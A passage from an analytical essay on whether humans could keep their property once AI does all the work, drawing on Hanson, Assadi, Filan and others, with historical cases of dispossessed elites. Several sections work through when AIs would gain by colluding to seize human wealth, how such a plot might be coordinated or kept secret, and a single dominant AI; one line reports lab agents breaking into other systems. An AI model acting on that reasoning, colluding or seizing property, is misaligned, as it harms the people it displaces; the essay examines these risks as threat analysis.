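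We can get around this by assuming that a fixed fraction of people's returns, q, leaks to AI agents each year. The human share then changes at the rate

dh/dt = −c × h(1 − h) − q × r × h.

The new term is not zero when h is 1, so agents can acquire wealth even if they start with none. The table assumes that they start with none and that the return is 10 per cent.

| Part of people's returns that leaks | Years until agents own half, if people spend nothing | Growth of total wealth by then | Years until agents own half, if people spend 4% of their wealth a year |
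|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 693 | about 10^30 times | 91 |
| 10% | 69 | about 1,000 times | 36 |
| 50% | 14 | 4 times | 11 |

A 1 per cent leak is harmless by itself, because total wealth would have to double 100 times before agents owned half, and growth would reach physical limits long before that. But the leak gives agents their first capital, which then grows faster than human wealth because people spend and the agents don't. Millidge is therefore right that a tiny leak can start a large decline in the human share, but the decline also depends on people's spending.

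He thinks the actual leak is much larger, and guesses that existing owners get less than half of the new value created today. But today's newcomers are people, so their gains stay within human wealth. Trammell and Patel expect AI to have nearly the opposite effect. New founders' fortunes now help keep old fortunes from dominating, but if future founders are AI systems that somebody owns, their profits will go to existing owners. The two views differ mainly on whether AI founders would belong to people or to themselves.

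*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) gives a sense of how far this process could go between countries. In its simulation, a country pays about an eighth of its output in licence fees to foreign owners of AI, who eventually own about 70 per cent of the country's capital, or almost all of it if the fees grow along with automation. Wossnig presents these as results of the model's assumptions, not as forecasts.

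### Who gets the best returns?

Large investors already have access to opportunities that small ones don't. *Capital in the 22nd Century* reports that private companies held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. A growing part of companies' value lies in assets such as unpublished technology. Small investors can't easily judge what these are worth, and a company that published the details might destroy their value. Large investors can examine the company in private, so they are willing to pay more for a stake. Trammell and Patel add that if a few people owned nearly everything, companies would have little reason to sell shares to the public.

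Small investors have some indirect access. Microsoft, for example, is a public company that owns part of OpenAI, so Microsoft's shareholders own a little of OpenAI. AI might also make it cheaper to value unpublished technology or to pool small savings. Trammell and Patel think such changes could narrow the gap in returns but probably would not close it.

Unequal access to investments favours the rich, but that doesn't necessarily give AI agents an advantage over people. An agent with $50,000 would be a small investor, and would have as much trouble as any other buying into a private company. It would do better by starting a company of its own, as in Millidge's argument.

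Gaps in returns must also last to change the long-run trend. According to Wossnig, research on Norwegian households by Fagereng, Guiso, Malacrino and Pistaferri shows that returns differ persistently, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Wossnig's simulation assumes that 92 per cent of a household's advantage in returns carries over from one year to the next. A 5-point advantage that fades at this rate eventually makes a household about 1.9 times as rich as it would otherwise be. If it never faded, the household would be 4.5 times as rich after 30 years, and the multiple would keep growing.

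### Could people invest as well as the agents do?

People could hire the same AI systems to manage their money. Trammell and Patel expect that everyone with the same budget for investment advice would eventually get equally good advice. People with small fortunes might still spend a larger share of their wealth on it. Research that costs $10,000 a year takes 1 per cent of a $1 million fortune but only 0.001 per cent of a $1 billion one. Thousands of small investors can share that cost through a fund, however.

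The LessWrong essay *If all invested dollars are managed by agents* imagines that everyone tells the same powerful AI to earn the highest possible return. Every invested dollar earns something, but owners' shares still diverge because some start with more money, get access to the AI earlier or are luckier. These causes don't clearly favour AI agents. Luck can help people or agents, people would begin with most of the capital, and early access would go to the companies that build AI, which people now own.

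Owners with the same adviser may still want to take different risks. Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain 50 per cent or lose 40 per cent each year. An investor who puts in all her wealth every year turns $100 into $90 after one gain and one loss. One who puts in a quarter each year and keeps the rest in cash ends up with $101.25. A quarter is the share given by the Kelly rule, a formula for maximising long-run growth. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone has the same saving rate and the same opportunities, people who invest in roughly this way almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth. A household that lives on its returns may choose to take less risk, because one bad year could leave it with too little to live on. Its wealth would then grow more slowly than that of an agent that followed the rule.

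A broad fund would solve only part of the problem, because it can't buy into AI-run companies that have no shareholders.

Families could keep saving across generations by using trusts that limit how much heirs can withdraw. If all human wealth were in trusts that paid out 1 per cent a year, agents that began with 1 per cent of all wealth would need about 460 years to catch up. Trammell and Patel expect such trusts to become more common under full automation, when heirs could no longer rebuild a lost fortune. They think most wealth will eventually belong to owners who started out rich, save nearly everything, invest by the Kelly rule, and can bind themselves and their successors to keep saving and investing this way.

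AI agents would probably start out poor, but they might do well on the other three counts. Trammell and Patel suggest that AIs may find it much easier than people to commit to a policy. People could gain the same advantage by making an AI the trustee of the family fortune, with instructions that no heir can change. The trust would then save as steadily as an AI agent, but if nobody could overrule the trustee, the fortune would have become AI-held wealth.

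## Why might people live on as wealthy retirees?

If people owned a shrinking share of wealth in an economy they neither worked in nor understood, they would depend on AI agents to respect their property. According to the retiree view, which Hanson developed over many years, the agents might well do so. People would live on property income among far more capable AIs, as retired people live among workers today, and even a small share of a vast economy would keep them rich. Later writers have looked for reasons why AIs that care nothing for people might still leave their property alone.

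### A country to retire in

In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes asking his students what sort of robots they would want in the future. Most wanted weak robots that were low in status and easy to kill. At a workshop a few days earlier, experts had mostly agreed that robots must have the right values. Hanson thinks both groups overlooked law, which he considers more important.

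Hanson compares the choice to emigration. Someone who had to leave her country would want a place where people valued her skills, goods were cheap and nobody would rob her. She wouldn't look for a country full of short, sickly people, or pick one by comparing answers to a survey about values. If she were retiring, her skills would matter less, but she would still want low prices and safety from theft. He thinks everyone will be in the retiree's position once machines are vastly more capable than people.

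Hanson's main condition is that AIs keep the peace with people under the same law that they use among themselves. A special law to protect humans might last only as long as AIs cared about humans. AIs would have selfish reasons to maintain a law that also settled their own disputes over theft and contracts. Hanson writes that people's "retirement income" should then buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

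Values still matter a little in this account, but shared values can make you worse off. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson gives the example of rich neighbours who also love sea views and outbid you for them. Their wealth would do you less harm if they preferred mountains.

### Retirement in *The Age of Em*

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes in detail one future in which brain emulations, which he calls ems, take over nearly all work and crowd into a few dense cities. Humans live far from those cities, mostly in comfort, on their investments in the em economy. That economy might double every month or so. At one doubling a month, $10,000 in savings that kept pace with it would grow to about $41 million in a year.

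In his TED talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson addresses why ems wouldn't kill people and take their property by pointing out that workers today don't do this to the many retirees around them. One reason is that it would disrupt institutions that workers and retirees share, and other groups "would wonder who's next".

Ems would also have retirements to protect. *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016) quotes Hanson's estimate that an em has a useful career of perhaps a century, as the em experiences time. A typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed, so its career takes about five weeks of calendar time. It then retires to a much slower speed, which costs far less. Many ems are short-lived copies that end after a few hours, but any em that expects a long life must expect to spend most of it retired.

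On Econlib, Caplan summed up the book as predicting that biological humans "have a great life". Hanson himself claims less, saying in the talk that, "plausibly", ems "may well let humans retire in peace". In the book, he says only that existing institutions "may" protect the weak, and warns that a collapse or revolution could kill humans and retired ems alike. He also warns that people who own little besides their ability to work may starve unless they acquire assets, insurance or some sharing arrangement in time.

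The em era might last only a year or two, and Hanson doesn't claim to know what would follow it. A person could enjoy 30 years of retirement only if the law survived what a typical em experiences as 30,000 years of history, and even a small risk of revolt adds up over such a period.

Ems are copies of people, and Hanson expects them to look on humans with "nostalgia and gratitude". Other kinds of AI might not feel this way, so the view that people will live on as wealthy retirees needs an argument that doesn't depend on AI's affection for them.

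### Property as a shared convention

Assadi makes such an argument in *The case for AI property rights*. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He expects AIs to end up with most property in any case, because they will earn more than people and invest the money. His argument, unlike Salib and Goldstein's, doesn't depend on AIs wanting human labour, because people could live entirely on income from what they own.

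He treats property as the solution to a coordination game, a situation in which each party's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Drivers keep to the right, for example, because they expect everyone else to, whatever they feel about one another. Similarly, an owner has reason to leave other people's property alone if she expects them to leave hers alone and to side against thieves.

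Assadi's main illustration is Alaska, where everything except federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Divided equally, the seized property would come to about $3,000 for each American outside Alaska. Some Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the other states hold back mainly because everyone would then wonder which state came next. People who expect to lose their property have little reason to work or invest, so there would soon be less to buy.

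He supports the last point with Soviet Russia, which nationalised industry without compensation and seized crops between 1918 and 1921. Industrial output fell by about 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, though the First World War and a civil war caused some of the decline. The case is also only partly relevant, because the Bolsheviks took grain from the peasants who grew it, and peasants who expect to lose their grain grow less. Retired humans would not be working, so taking their property would reduce output only if it frightened the AIs that did the work.

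A simple calculation shows how frightened they would have to be. Let h be the human share of wealth, and suppose the agents take all of it and divide it in proportion to what each already owns. An agent with wealth W then has W/(1 − h). Let q be the extra chance that it later loses everything because of the precedent. Its expected wealth is

(1 − q) × W/(1 − h),

which is more than W only if q is smaller than h. When people own a tenth of all wealth, taking it makes each agent 11 per cent richer, so an agent that cares only about its expected wealth should refuse if the precedent adds more than a 10 per cent chance of ruin. The calculation leaves out the cost of the fight and any fall in output, both of which would make taking less attractive.

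Even agents that expected to gain would have trouble organising the theft. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong essay that takes up Hanson's claim, describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. To rob a minority, a plotter must persuade holders of most of the power to break that promise together, and any of them might report the plot. If there were 1,000 equally powerful AIs, the plotter would need 500 allies. If each one it approached had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that none would do so is less than 1 per cent. With only three AIs, the plotter would need one ally and would have a 99 per cent chance of keeping the plot secret.

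### AIs that expect to become obsolete

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan doubts that AIs would see themselves in the position of people the way an American can easily imagine being an Alaskan. If people produced nothing and AIs did everything that mattered, the AIs could distinguish useful owners from useless ones and take the property of the useless without alarming anyone who worked.

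Assadi replies that most AIs will be useless one day. He imagines three grades of AI, from A, the weakest, to C, the best. All three work at first, but progress continues, and eventually nobody needs the A AIs. They still own what they saved, so they now live off their wealth, as people do. If AIs had already established that useless owners lose their property, the A AIs would lose theirs too.

The table shows the earlier calculation for this example, assuming that people own a tenth of all wealth and that, once AIs have robbed people, an obsolete AI has a 20 per cent chance of losing everything. These figures and the chances of becoming obsolete are only illustrative.

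| Grade of AI | Chance of becoming obsolete | Extra chance of ruin (q) | Does robbing people pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 18% | No |
| B | 60% | 12% | No |
| C | 5% | 1% | Yes |

This motive is stronger in patient agents. An agent that reinvests everything will be at its richest when it becomes obsolete, while one that spends its income as it arrives will have little left to lose. The agents that dilute the human share fastest therefore have the most reason to want idle owners to be safe.

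The argument assumes that AIs can't keep up with progress. If an old AI could always buy an upgrade, it wouldn't need to fear becoming obsolete. Assadi asks why people couldn't upgrade themselves too, perhaps as digital copies of their brains. Filan thinks upgrading would be easier for AIs, because engineers can design them for it, while human brains didn't evolve to be upgraded.

Filan suggests that progress might also end if AIs eventually reach the best possible design, since no better AI could then surpass the top grade. Assadi answers that fashions and ways of organising companies would keep changing, so the best AI for one period might not be the best for the next, though he calls this speculative. He also suggests that some AIs might want to work for a while and then retire to enjoy their wealth. His argument doesn't depend on this, and a company that builds an AI to do work has little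 reason to make it want that.

If C AIs never become obsolete, Assadi's argument depends on what the other AIs do. In Filan's version, the best AIs do 60 per cent of the work and weaker ones do 40 per cent. If the best ones rob people, the weaker ones may refuse to work for their old wages. If people own a tenth of all wealth, a strike that cut the value of the C AIs' property by 10 per cent would cancel what they gained from the robbery.

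Filan answers that the C AIs could also get rid of the weaker AIs and run more copies of themselves on the same computers. This makes conquest more tempting than it is for humans, who can't copy themselves. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck their computers first. He adds that small, cheap AIs might remain the best choice for simple repetitive work, so the victors would end up having to rebuild them. Neither claims to know whether valuable computers would be easy to destroy.

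### A line between people and AIs

AIs might agree to rob only humans. One reader of Overcoming Bias' *Retiring Humans* objected that robots would have a clear characteristic to coordinate around, unlike any large group in present societies. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains that a clear division between AIs and humans would be dangerous because each AI could expect the others to take its side, so nobody would need to organise a risky plot. AIs would also have less reason to fear being robbed next, because robbing humans would look like a special case.

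In the example above, suppose the clear line cuts an obsolete AI's chance of later losing everything from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. Even a grade A AI then faces only a 4.5 per cent extra chance of ruin, so AIs of every grade gain from robbing people.

Assadi thinks the dividing line between people and AIs is less natural than it looks. Most divisions between groups never lead to war, and AIs would differ greatly in ability and work alongside people in organisations, so an alliance might just as easily include both. But if people denied all AIs any rights, every AI would share the same grievance against them. Assadi therefore sees property rights as a way to make the division less important. The LessWrong essay similarly recommends a wide variety of robots, including mixtures of robot and human, and warns against separate laws for humans and robots. The American state bans on AI personhood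 are a legal separation of this kind.

### AIs that coordinate better than people

Property law is useful because owners can't fully trust one another. If AIs could make unbreakable agreements, they could agree to take everything from people and then stop, without setting a precedent that put their own property at risk.

Assadi doubts that intelligence alone would let AIs make agreements they can trust. According to bargaining theory, even rational parties can fail to agree when they have private information or can't commit in advance to keeping their promises. Two AIs might both want to divide human property, but neither can be sure that the other will keep its promise after it has doubled in strength. They could show each other their code, but both people and AIs struggle to predict what a neural network will do from its inner workings. They could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that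 enforces the agreement, but one party might hide a flaw in it that a weaker party might be unable to detect.

Filan sees more room for improvement. Developers can record everything an AI learned from and inspect its artificial neurons, which nobody can do with a person. He also suggests that AIs might run accurate simulations of one another. Assadi accepts that this would be very useful, since a business could simulate a potential partner in a thousand situations to see whether the partner would commit fraud. He thinks people could be simulated too if someone made digital copies of their brains, even if simulating an AI remained much cheaper.

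People might also be left out of the agreement because they could be to AIs what ants are to us, and we don't make contracts with ants. Assadi answers that people, unlike ants, can understand an offer. He draws on the researcher Katja Grace, who argued that ants could do valuable work, such as cleaning pipes, and that we don't trade with them mainly because we can't explain the offer. Filan replies that AIs may come to rely on arrangements as far beyond people's understanding as a joint-stock company is beyond an ant's.

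Assadi compares retired humans living alongside AIs to a man who sells ice cream on a beach in a world with Amazon. The man probably doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure or its software, but he understands ownership and sale, and Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. People would likewise need to understand only enough to hold shares and spend the income. The comparison is weak, however, in that a government stronger than Amazon protects the seller, while retired humans would need AIs to enforce the law against other AIs.

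Filan's best evidence against the fear of being next is how people treat animals. People who expect AIs to become far smarter than humans could refuse to eat pigs to set a good example for those AIs. Most people eat pigs, and Filan believes that vegetarians are a minority even among those who work on the dangers of AI. Assadi answers that pigs don't respect anyone else's life or property, so people who eat them aren't breaking a shared convention. He adds that most people have never thought about the example they set for AIs, whereas every AI will know that better ones are coming. But the people Filan had in mind have thought about it, and most of them still eat meat.

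### A single dominant AI

Hanson's argument fails if one AI is stronger than everyone else combined, because that AI has no need to reassure anyone. Assadi accepts that his own argument fails then too. A reader of *Prefer Law to Values* made much the same complaint, writing that people fear a robot that seizes all power, and that law would protect them only if robots were plentiful and kept one another in check.

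Assadi thinks one AI is unlikely to get so far ahead. It would probably need a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software ever faster without needing more chips. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, whether this happens depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research doubles. If AIs do the research, more efficient software speeds it up. Each doubling of total research then takes about 30 per cent less time than the last if r is 1.5, so progress keeps accelerating, but about 40 per cent longer if r is 0.5, so progress slows down.

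Assadi thinks r is about as likely as not to have been above 1 in recent years, but the data are poor. Research in those years was also more productive than it would be with a fixed stock of chips, because researchers gained many more chips and much more data. Early in 2026 he guessed that the chance of a software intelligence explosion was 5 to 10 per cent. Although he defends the retiree view, he also told Filan, again as a guess, that the overall risk of human extinction or enslavement might be 5 to 10 per cent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't.

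### What else protects human retirees?

When Hanson gave a talk to about 70 retired people, many of them thought that only empathy stopped everyone else from killing retirees and taking their things. In *Retiring Humans*, he writes that people find it hard to appreciate the economic reasons for respecting property.

His audience had a point, though, because the law isn't retirees' only protection. Retirees vote, and so do their children. Nearly every worker has parents or grandparents and expects to grow old. We therefore can't learn much from retirees' safety about how well the law alone would protect them. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* makes this criticism about empathy, and Assadi told Filan that he didn't want to rely too much on the comparison because people have special norms about the old.

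Obsolescence could play the role of old age if AIs expected to become obsolete as surely as people expect to grow old. Affection is another possible reason. Assadi says Claude, Anthropic's AI model, already loves humans in something like the way people love dogs. Filan replies that this is little evidence about other companies' models. Assadi himself expects later generations of AI to drift from the values of the first ones.

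A better test of the law is how societies treat people whom the majority wouldn't mind robbing. The LessWrong essay suggests criminals, certain foreigners and hated minorities. It concludes that most of them have fared terribly at times but usually much better than they would have without law, though its author hadn't studied the evidence closely. It also predicts some losses, because a majority can easily steal from a minority while pretending to do justice.

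The retiree view is less convincing about partial losses of wealth than about total ones. A heavy tax on idle owners would not break any law, and working AIs could support it without fearing for their lives. Assadi expects wars and revolutions to continue and some people to lose their property. He argues only that this is very different from AIs taking everything.

### Giving AIs a stake in existing law

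Patel argues that people should bring AIs into their legal and economic systems while people still have something to bargain with. At first, people will own the computing power, factories and power supplies, and they will be the customers. A group of AIs could build its own civilisation in the desert, but it would grow faster by leasing car factories from people. AIs that stayed within the law would outgrow these exiles, provided the law was not too burdensome. For example, if exiles grew at 5 per cent a year and lawful firms at 10 per cent before tax, the lawful firms would stay ahead if tax cut their growth by less than 5 points.

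Patel thinks existing institutions could adapt to protect people who no longer work. Legislators in 1780 did not foresee a company with Apple's size and reach, yet the American government governs Apple. One reader objected that governments have always depended on human workers for their power, so this record can't show that they would protect people who do no work.

Patel uses support for the old to illustrate how the arrangement might feel to AIs. He estimates that roughly a fifth of a high earner's income in the United States goes to old people. Few workers would choose to give that much to strangers, but they pay because it is easier than breaking the law or moving abroad. They might well leave if the rate were 99 per cent or if the law forbade them to work. Patel concludes that people should tax AIs moderately, keep their contracts with them and treat them decently.

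The alternative is to make AIs care about people so much that they willingly give up wealth. Patel considers this naive as a general plan. If Peru wanted a lasting agreement with China, he writes, it wouldn't try to make every Chinese leader fall in love with Peru. Hanson makes a similar point in *Chalmers Reply #2*, on Overcoming Bias, about the philosopher David Chalmers's ideal of proving that AI systems and all their successors would always have benign values. Hanson thinks this would require strict control of every later generation, and that enforcing contracts would be easier and safer.

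However, people could try both approaches. One reader of Hanson's 2009 post asked why anyone who could build robots that value obeying the law wouldn't also give them other good values. Filan raised the same difficulty with part of Assadi's proposal. Assadi thinks that letting AIs demand wages would reward companies for solving the problem of AI goals, because a company would recover its costs only by training AIs that wanted to hand over some of their pay. Filan objected that a company that could do this could probably make its AIs want whatever it liked, and property rights would then add little to human safety. Assadi agreed that property rights would be nearly pointless if this control lasted forever, but he expects it to weaken as AIs produce new generations and wants property law in place before it does.

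### What the view requires

The retiree view depends on many AIs making independent decisions, so counting copies could be misleading. If a thousand AIs are all copies of three models, and copies of the same model always act together, a plotter may need to win over only one other model. Having many independent AIs creates a different danger, because any one of them might start taking property. Filan supposes, for illustration, that each AI might have a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 39 per cent with 100 AIs and 92 per cent with 500. Once property is less secure, the other AIs have less reason to respect it, and more of them could start taking it. Assadi thinks AIs might prevent this by policing one another. Having many AIs therefore helps people only if most of them reliably act against the first to steal.

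The change must also be gradual. Assadi thinks it probably will be, because AIs are far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, so people and AIs will have to work together for a long time. By the time people became useless, AIs would have acquired savings, contracts and debts under human law. He thinks property is least safe when a powerful society suddenly meets a much weaker one and they share no legal system, as happened when British settlers arrived in Tasmania.

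Shared financial systems would make it harder for AIs to rob people without putting other AIs' wealth at risk. Suppose people and AIs own shares in the same companies, sometimes through funds and trusts with both human and AI beneficiaries. To take only what belongs to people, the AIs would have to decide which claims were human, and each decision could threaten an AI with a stake in the same fund. If AIs instead held their wealth in separate companies and currencies, they could cancel every human claim without affecting their own.

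People would also have to respect the AIs' property. Assadi told Filan he wouldn't be at all optimistic about people who went around killing AIs.

Finally, most AIs would have to obey the law. In 2026, agents belonging to AI laboratories broke into other organisations' computer systems, so we can't assume that capable agents are law-abiding by default. But those agents had no property to lose, so we can't infer from the intrusions whether owning some would have given them a reason to comply.

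## What happened to earlier owners who lost their economic role or political power?

Many propertied groups have lost the economic role or political power that first made them rich. Some stayed wealthy for generations, some sold their property on good terms, and some lost everything within a few years. Their histories are the closest available test of the claim that people could live on their property among AIs that no longer need them.

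### British aristocrats: dilution, then taxes

Beren Millidge bases his forecast of dilution partly on what happened to the landed aristocracy. Its members owned most of the land, dominated politics and were well placed to pay for the new factories, canals and railways. Yet within one or two centuries they had become minor players, even in countries where nobody took their land by force. Millidge thinks one reason was that few people knew how to run a factory while many landowners had sites to rent, so the industrialists kept most of the gains. He adds that a minor descendant with a country house today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several hundred years ago.

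Land became less important in the economy, much as he describes. Piketty estimates that farmland made up more than half of Britain's capital in 1700 and less than a tenth by 1910. From the 1870s, cheap American grain pushed down farm prices and rents, and the price of English farmland eventually fell by more than half. A family that owned only farms would have become poorer and held a smaller share of the country's wealth.

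The aristocrats' wealth held up much better than the value of their land. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) uses probate records, the official valuations of what people leave when they die, to track the wealth of hereditary peers. Their average wealth did not fall during the agricultural depression, even relative to the wider economy. Serious decline began only with the Second World War. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* reports that the average fell from more than £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century to about £5 million later. It began to recover in the 1980s and regained its Victorian level in purchasing power, though not in relative terms.

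Taxes explain the timing better than farm prices do. The top rate of death duty, a tax on what people leave to their heirs, rose from 8 per cent in 1894 to 40 per cent after the First World War and 80 per cent after the Second. Paying 80 per cent of a family's fortune in tax once every 30 years slows its growth as much as spending an extra 5.4 per cent of it each year. At a tax rate of 8 per cent, the equivalent is less than 0.3 per cent a year.

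Many families avoided part of the tax by giving property away early or putting it in trusts. Probate records miss much of this wealth, so the real decline was probably smaller than they show. But the share of the country's wealth owned by the richest 1 per cent of Britons also fell, from about 70 per cent around 1900 to less than 20 per cent by the early 1980s. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* also finds that peers from newer business families began much richer than the old landed peers but ended up with similar fortunes. Aristocratic habits were therefore probably not the main cause of the decline.

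Britain thus only partly fits Millidge's account. Over two centuries, dilution ended landowners' dominance of the economy but left most of the great families rich. Their largest losses came from taxes that Parliament raised after 1911, when the House of Lords lost its power to veto most laws.

### The samurai: a payroll turned into bonds

Japan's samurai were hereditary warriors who also ran its local governments. Most owned no land, but each family had a hereditary stipend, which its lord paid from farmers' rice taxes. *The Economic Rehabilitation of the Samurai in the Early Meiji Period* (Harootunian, 1960) puts the class at about 1.8 million people in 400,000 families, or roughly one person in twenty.

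After a revolution in 1868, Japan's new central government abolished the lords' domains and created a conscript army. It no longer needed the samurai as a warrior class, but their stipends took up between a quarter and a third of its spending, according to *The Samurai Bond* (Basco and Tang, 2023). In 1876 it forced all remaining recipients to exchange their stipends for government bonds. Together with the bonds and cash from earlier, voluntary exchanges, the new bonds were worth nearly half of Japan's yearly national income.

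Most of the loss came before the bonds were issued. Nakamura, in *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)*, estimates that the stipends of retainers of the shogun, the military ruler who lost power in 1868, fell by about 82 per cent in less than two years. Elsewhere, stipends below the rank of lord fell by 44 per cent on average by 1871. The lords fared much better. In return for handing over his domain, each kept a tenth of its revenue as personal income, which was more than many had previously had for their own use.

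The bonds were worth 5 to 14 years of a recipient's remaining stipend, and the poorest received the best terms. Interest replaced 88 to 98 per cent of the income of most low-ranking samurai, but only 34 to 44 per cent of the income of the richest group. Nakamura finds that, counting the earlier cuts, the whole class's yearly income fell to about 42 per cent of its 1869 level, or about 35 per cent after adjusting for higher prices.

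Even with generous terms for those at the bottom, most samurai received too little in bonds to live on the interest. The average holder of the 7 per cent bonds received 415 yen of them, which brought in 29 yen a year, while a poor family needed between 100 and 120 yen. A family that needed 110 yen would have had to own about 1,570 yen in bonds, nearly four times the average holding. Only 519 people, most of them former lords, received enough to live in upper-class comfort, with an average of about 60,500 yen each.

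Some samurai revolted, and in 1877 the conscript army that had replaced them defeated the largest rebellion. Others became officials, teachers, soldiers or policemen. Inflation after the rebellion reduced the value of the samurai's bonds. Holders could also use their bonds as capital for new banks. Basco and Tang report that samurai and nobles supplied 76 per cent of the national banks' capital in 1879, but much of this was in a single bank owned by the nobility. Nakamura calculates that ordinary samurai put only 12 per cent of their bonds into national banks, and that their share of the banks' stock fell from 31 per cent in 1880 to 23 per cent in 1885, as merchants took over.

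### Landlords in Ireland, Japan and Taiwan

Irish landlords gave up their land on unusually comfortable terms. For decades tenants had organised rent strikes and demanded to own their farms, and courts had been cutting rents since 1881. In 1903 the British government offered to lend tenants the money to buy their farms. The encyclopedia article *Land Purchase Acts of 1903 and 1909* gives the average price as 22 times the yearly rent. The government added a 12 per cent bonus for landlords who sold their whole tenanted estate.

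A landlord who collected £1,000 a year in rent would receive £22,000 for the land and a £2,640 bonus, so he could replace his old income by earning about 4.1 per cent on the total. His tenants would repay the £22,000 at 3.25 per cent a year, or £715, well below their old rent. Both sides gained because the government could borrow more cheaply than either of them and taxpayers funded the bonus. Irish Farmers Journal's *The Irish land question* puts the scheme's estimated cost at £100 million, about £10 billion today, and says the scheme overpaid the landlords.

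Sales were voluntary at first. The Duke of Leinster's trustees sold his estate within months of the act, and *The sale of the Leinster estate* (2013) notes that sellers now received cash, whereas under earlier acts they had been paid in government stock. The tenants had about 68 years to repay. The proportion of farmers who owned their holdings rose from 3 to 63 per cent between 1870 and 1916, according to Irish Farmers Journal's *Ireland's land questions*. The genealogy company Findmypast estimates that tenants acquired about 13.5 million acres before independence.

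Landlords who sold their land still had to preserve the proceeds. By 1920, British prices had risen to about two and a half times their 1914 level, so the income of a landlord who had bought safe bonds lost more than half its purchasing power, though falling prices later restored some of it. *From landlord to rentier* (Mc Carthy, 2017) compares the Irish landlords with Russian nobles, whom the government had compensated for losing their serfs in 1861. It quotes a historian who thought the nobles had spent the money with little skill.

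Landlords in East Asia did much worse after 1945. In Japan, the American occupation authorities pressed for a reform that forced absentee landlords to sell all their farmland to the government and resident landlords to sell most of what they rented out. The government bought roughly a third of the country's farmland and sold it to the people who worked it. It based the price on 1945 values, but wholesale prices had risen about sixtyfold by 1949. Landlords received at most a few per cent of the land's earlier value, depending on when they were paid and how soon they spent the money. Their associations kept campaigning, and in 1965 parliament voted the landlords a further payment.

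Taiwan's government forced landlords to sell most of their rented land in 1953. It paid them two and a half times the yearly value of the main crop. Since a 1949 law had capped rents at 37.5 per cent of that crop, landlords received less than seven years' rent, compared with nearly 25 years' rent in Ireland. The government paid 70 per cent in bonds, which it repaid in rice or sweet potatoes, or in cash at the crops' current price, so inflation couldn't wipe out the bonds' value. It paid the other 30 per cent in shares in state-owned companies. Many landlords sold these shares cheaply, but a few families kept them and became industrialists.

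### French and German bondholders

Anyone who lends at a fixed rate can lose nearly everything to inflation, without a change in the law. By Piketty's figures, French prices rose about a hundredfold between 1913 and 1950, or 13 per cent a year, and German prices rose about three hundredfold, or 17 per cent a year. A French saver with a government bond that paid 3 per cent therefore lost about 9 per cent of her wealth a year on average, even if she reinvested all the interest.

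Piketty estimates that private wealth in the two countries fell from six or seven years of national income before the First World War to two or three years by 1950. Wartime bombing and shelling account for only about a quarter to a third of the fall. Most of the rest came from lost foreign investments, such as the tsarist bonds that Russia repudiated in 1918, low saving and low asset prices. Rent controls, nationalisation and new taxes made the remaining assets worth less to their owners.

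In Germany most of the loss came in a single burst of inflation. By late 1923 a trillion marks bought what one mark had bought before the war. Mortgage lenders later recovered 25 per cent of what they had lent. People who had held government bonds since before mid-1920 could eventually recover up to 12.5 per cent of the face value, while those who had bought later got 2.5 per cent. Creditors formed a political party to demand more, but it won only 1.6 per cent of the vote in 1928. Owners of factories and farms did far better, especially those with mortgages, because inflation wiped out most of their debt.

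British bondholders also lost, but much less. Prices in Britain rose about threefold between 1913 and 1950, so a fixed sum kept about a third of its purchasing power. Britain had also borrowed enormously, but it raised more in taxes during the First World War and controlled prices better afterwards.

In 1936 John Maynard Keynes looked forward to the "euthanasia of the rentier". He expected capital to become so plentiful within a generation or two that its return would fall close to zero and nobody could live on interest. This process depends on a falling return on capital, so it would not occur under full automation until land or raw materials became scarce. People often apply his phrase to inflation, a harsher process that did ruin French and German savers and requires only a government that owes more than it can or will repay.

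### Monasteries and Russian estates

In 1535 Henry VIII's officials surveyed the income of every monastery in England and Wales. The monks and nuns prayed for the dead, sheltered travellers and gave alms. The monasteries' total income exceeded the Crown's ordinary revenue. Henry had just broken with the Pope, their main protector, and wanted money for war. By 1540 he had closed all of the roughly 800 religious houses. Most monks who left quietly received a pension for life, often about £5 a year, which was close to a labourer's wage. Officials hanged several abbots who resisted.

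Within a decade the Crown had sold or given away more than half of the land, so thousands of landowners had a reason to defend the seizure. When Henry's Catholic daughter Mary came to power in 1553 and restored the old religion, even the Pope had to accept that the new owners would keep the land. Much the same happened in France, where the revolutionary government took the Church's land in 1789 to back a new paper currency. When the monarchy returned in 1814, the buyers kept their land. But nobles who had lost estates in the revolution were back in power, and in 1825 they voted themselves nearly a billion francs in bonds as compensation.

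In Russia, the Bolsheviks abolished private ownership of landed estates without compensation in November 1917. They repudiated the state's debts early in 1918 and nationalised all large industry by that summer. French holders of tsarist bonds waited until the 1990s for a token payment.

Assadi's example of an economy ruined by the seizure of property is Russia after the revolution, where industrial output fell by about 80 per cent. He told Filan that urban wages fell by two thirds and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people. Economic historians' estimates broadly support a collapse of that size. Alec Nove put the output of large-scale industry in 1921 at about a fifth of its 1913 level. Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison estimate that income per person was roughly a fifth lower in 1917 than in 1913, and had fallen by more than half by 1919. Most of the damage therefore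 came after the revolution, not during the world war.

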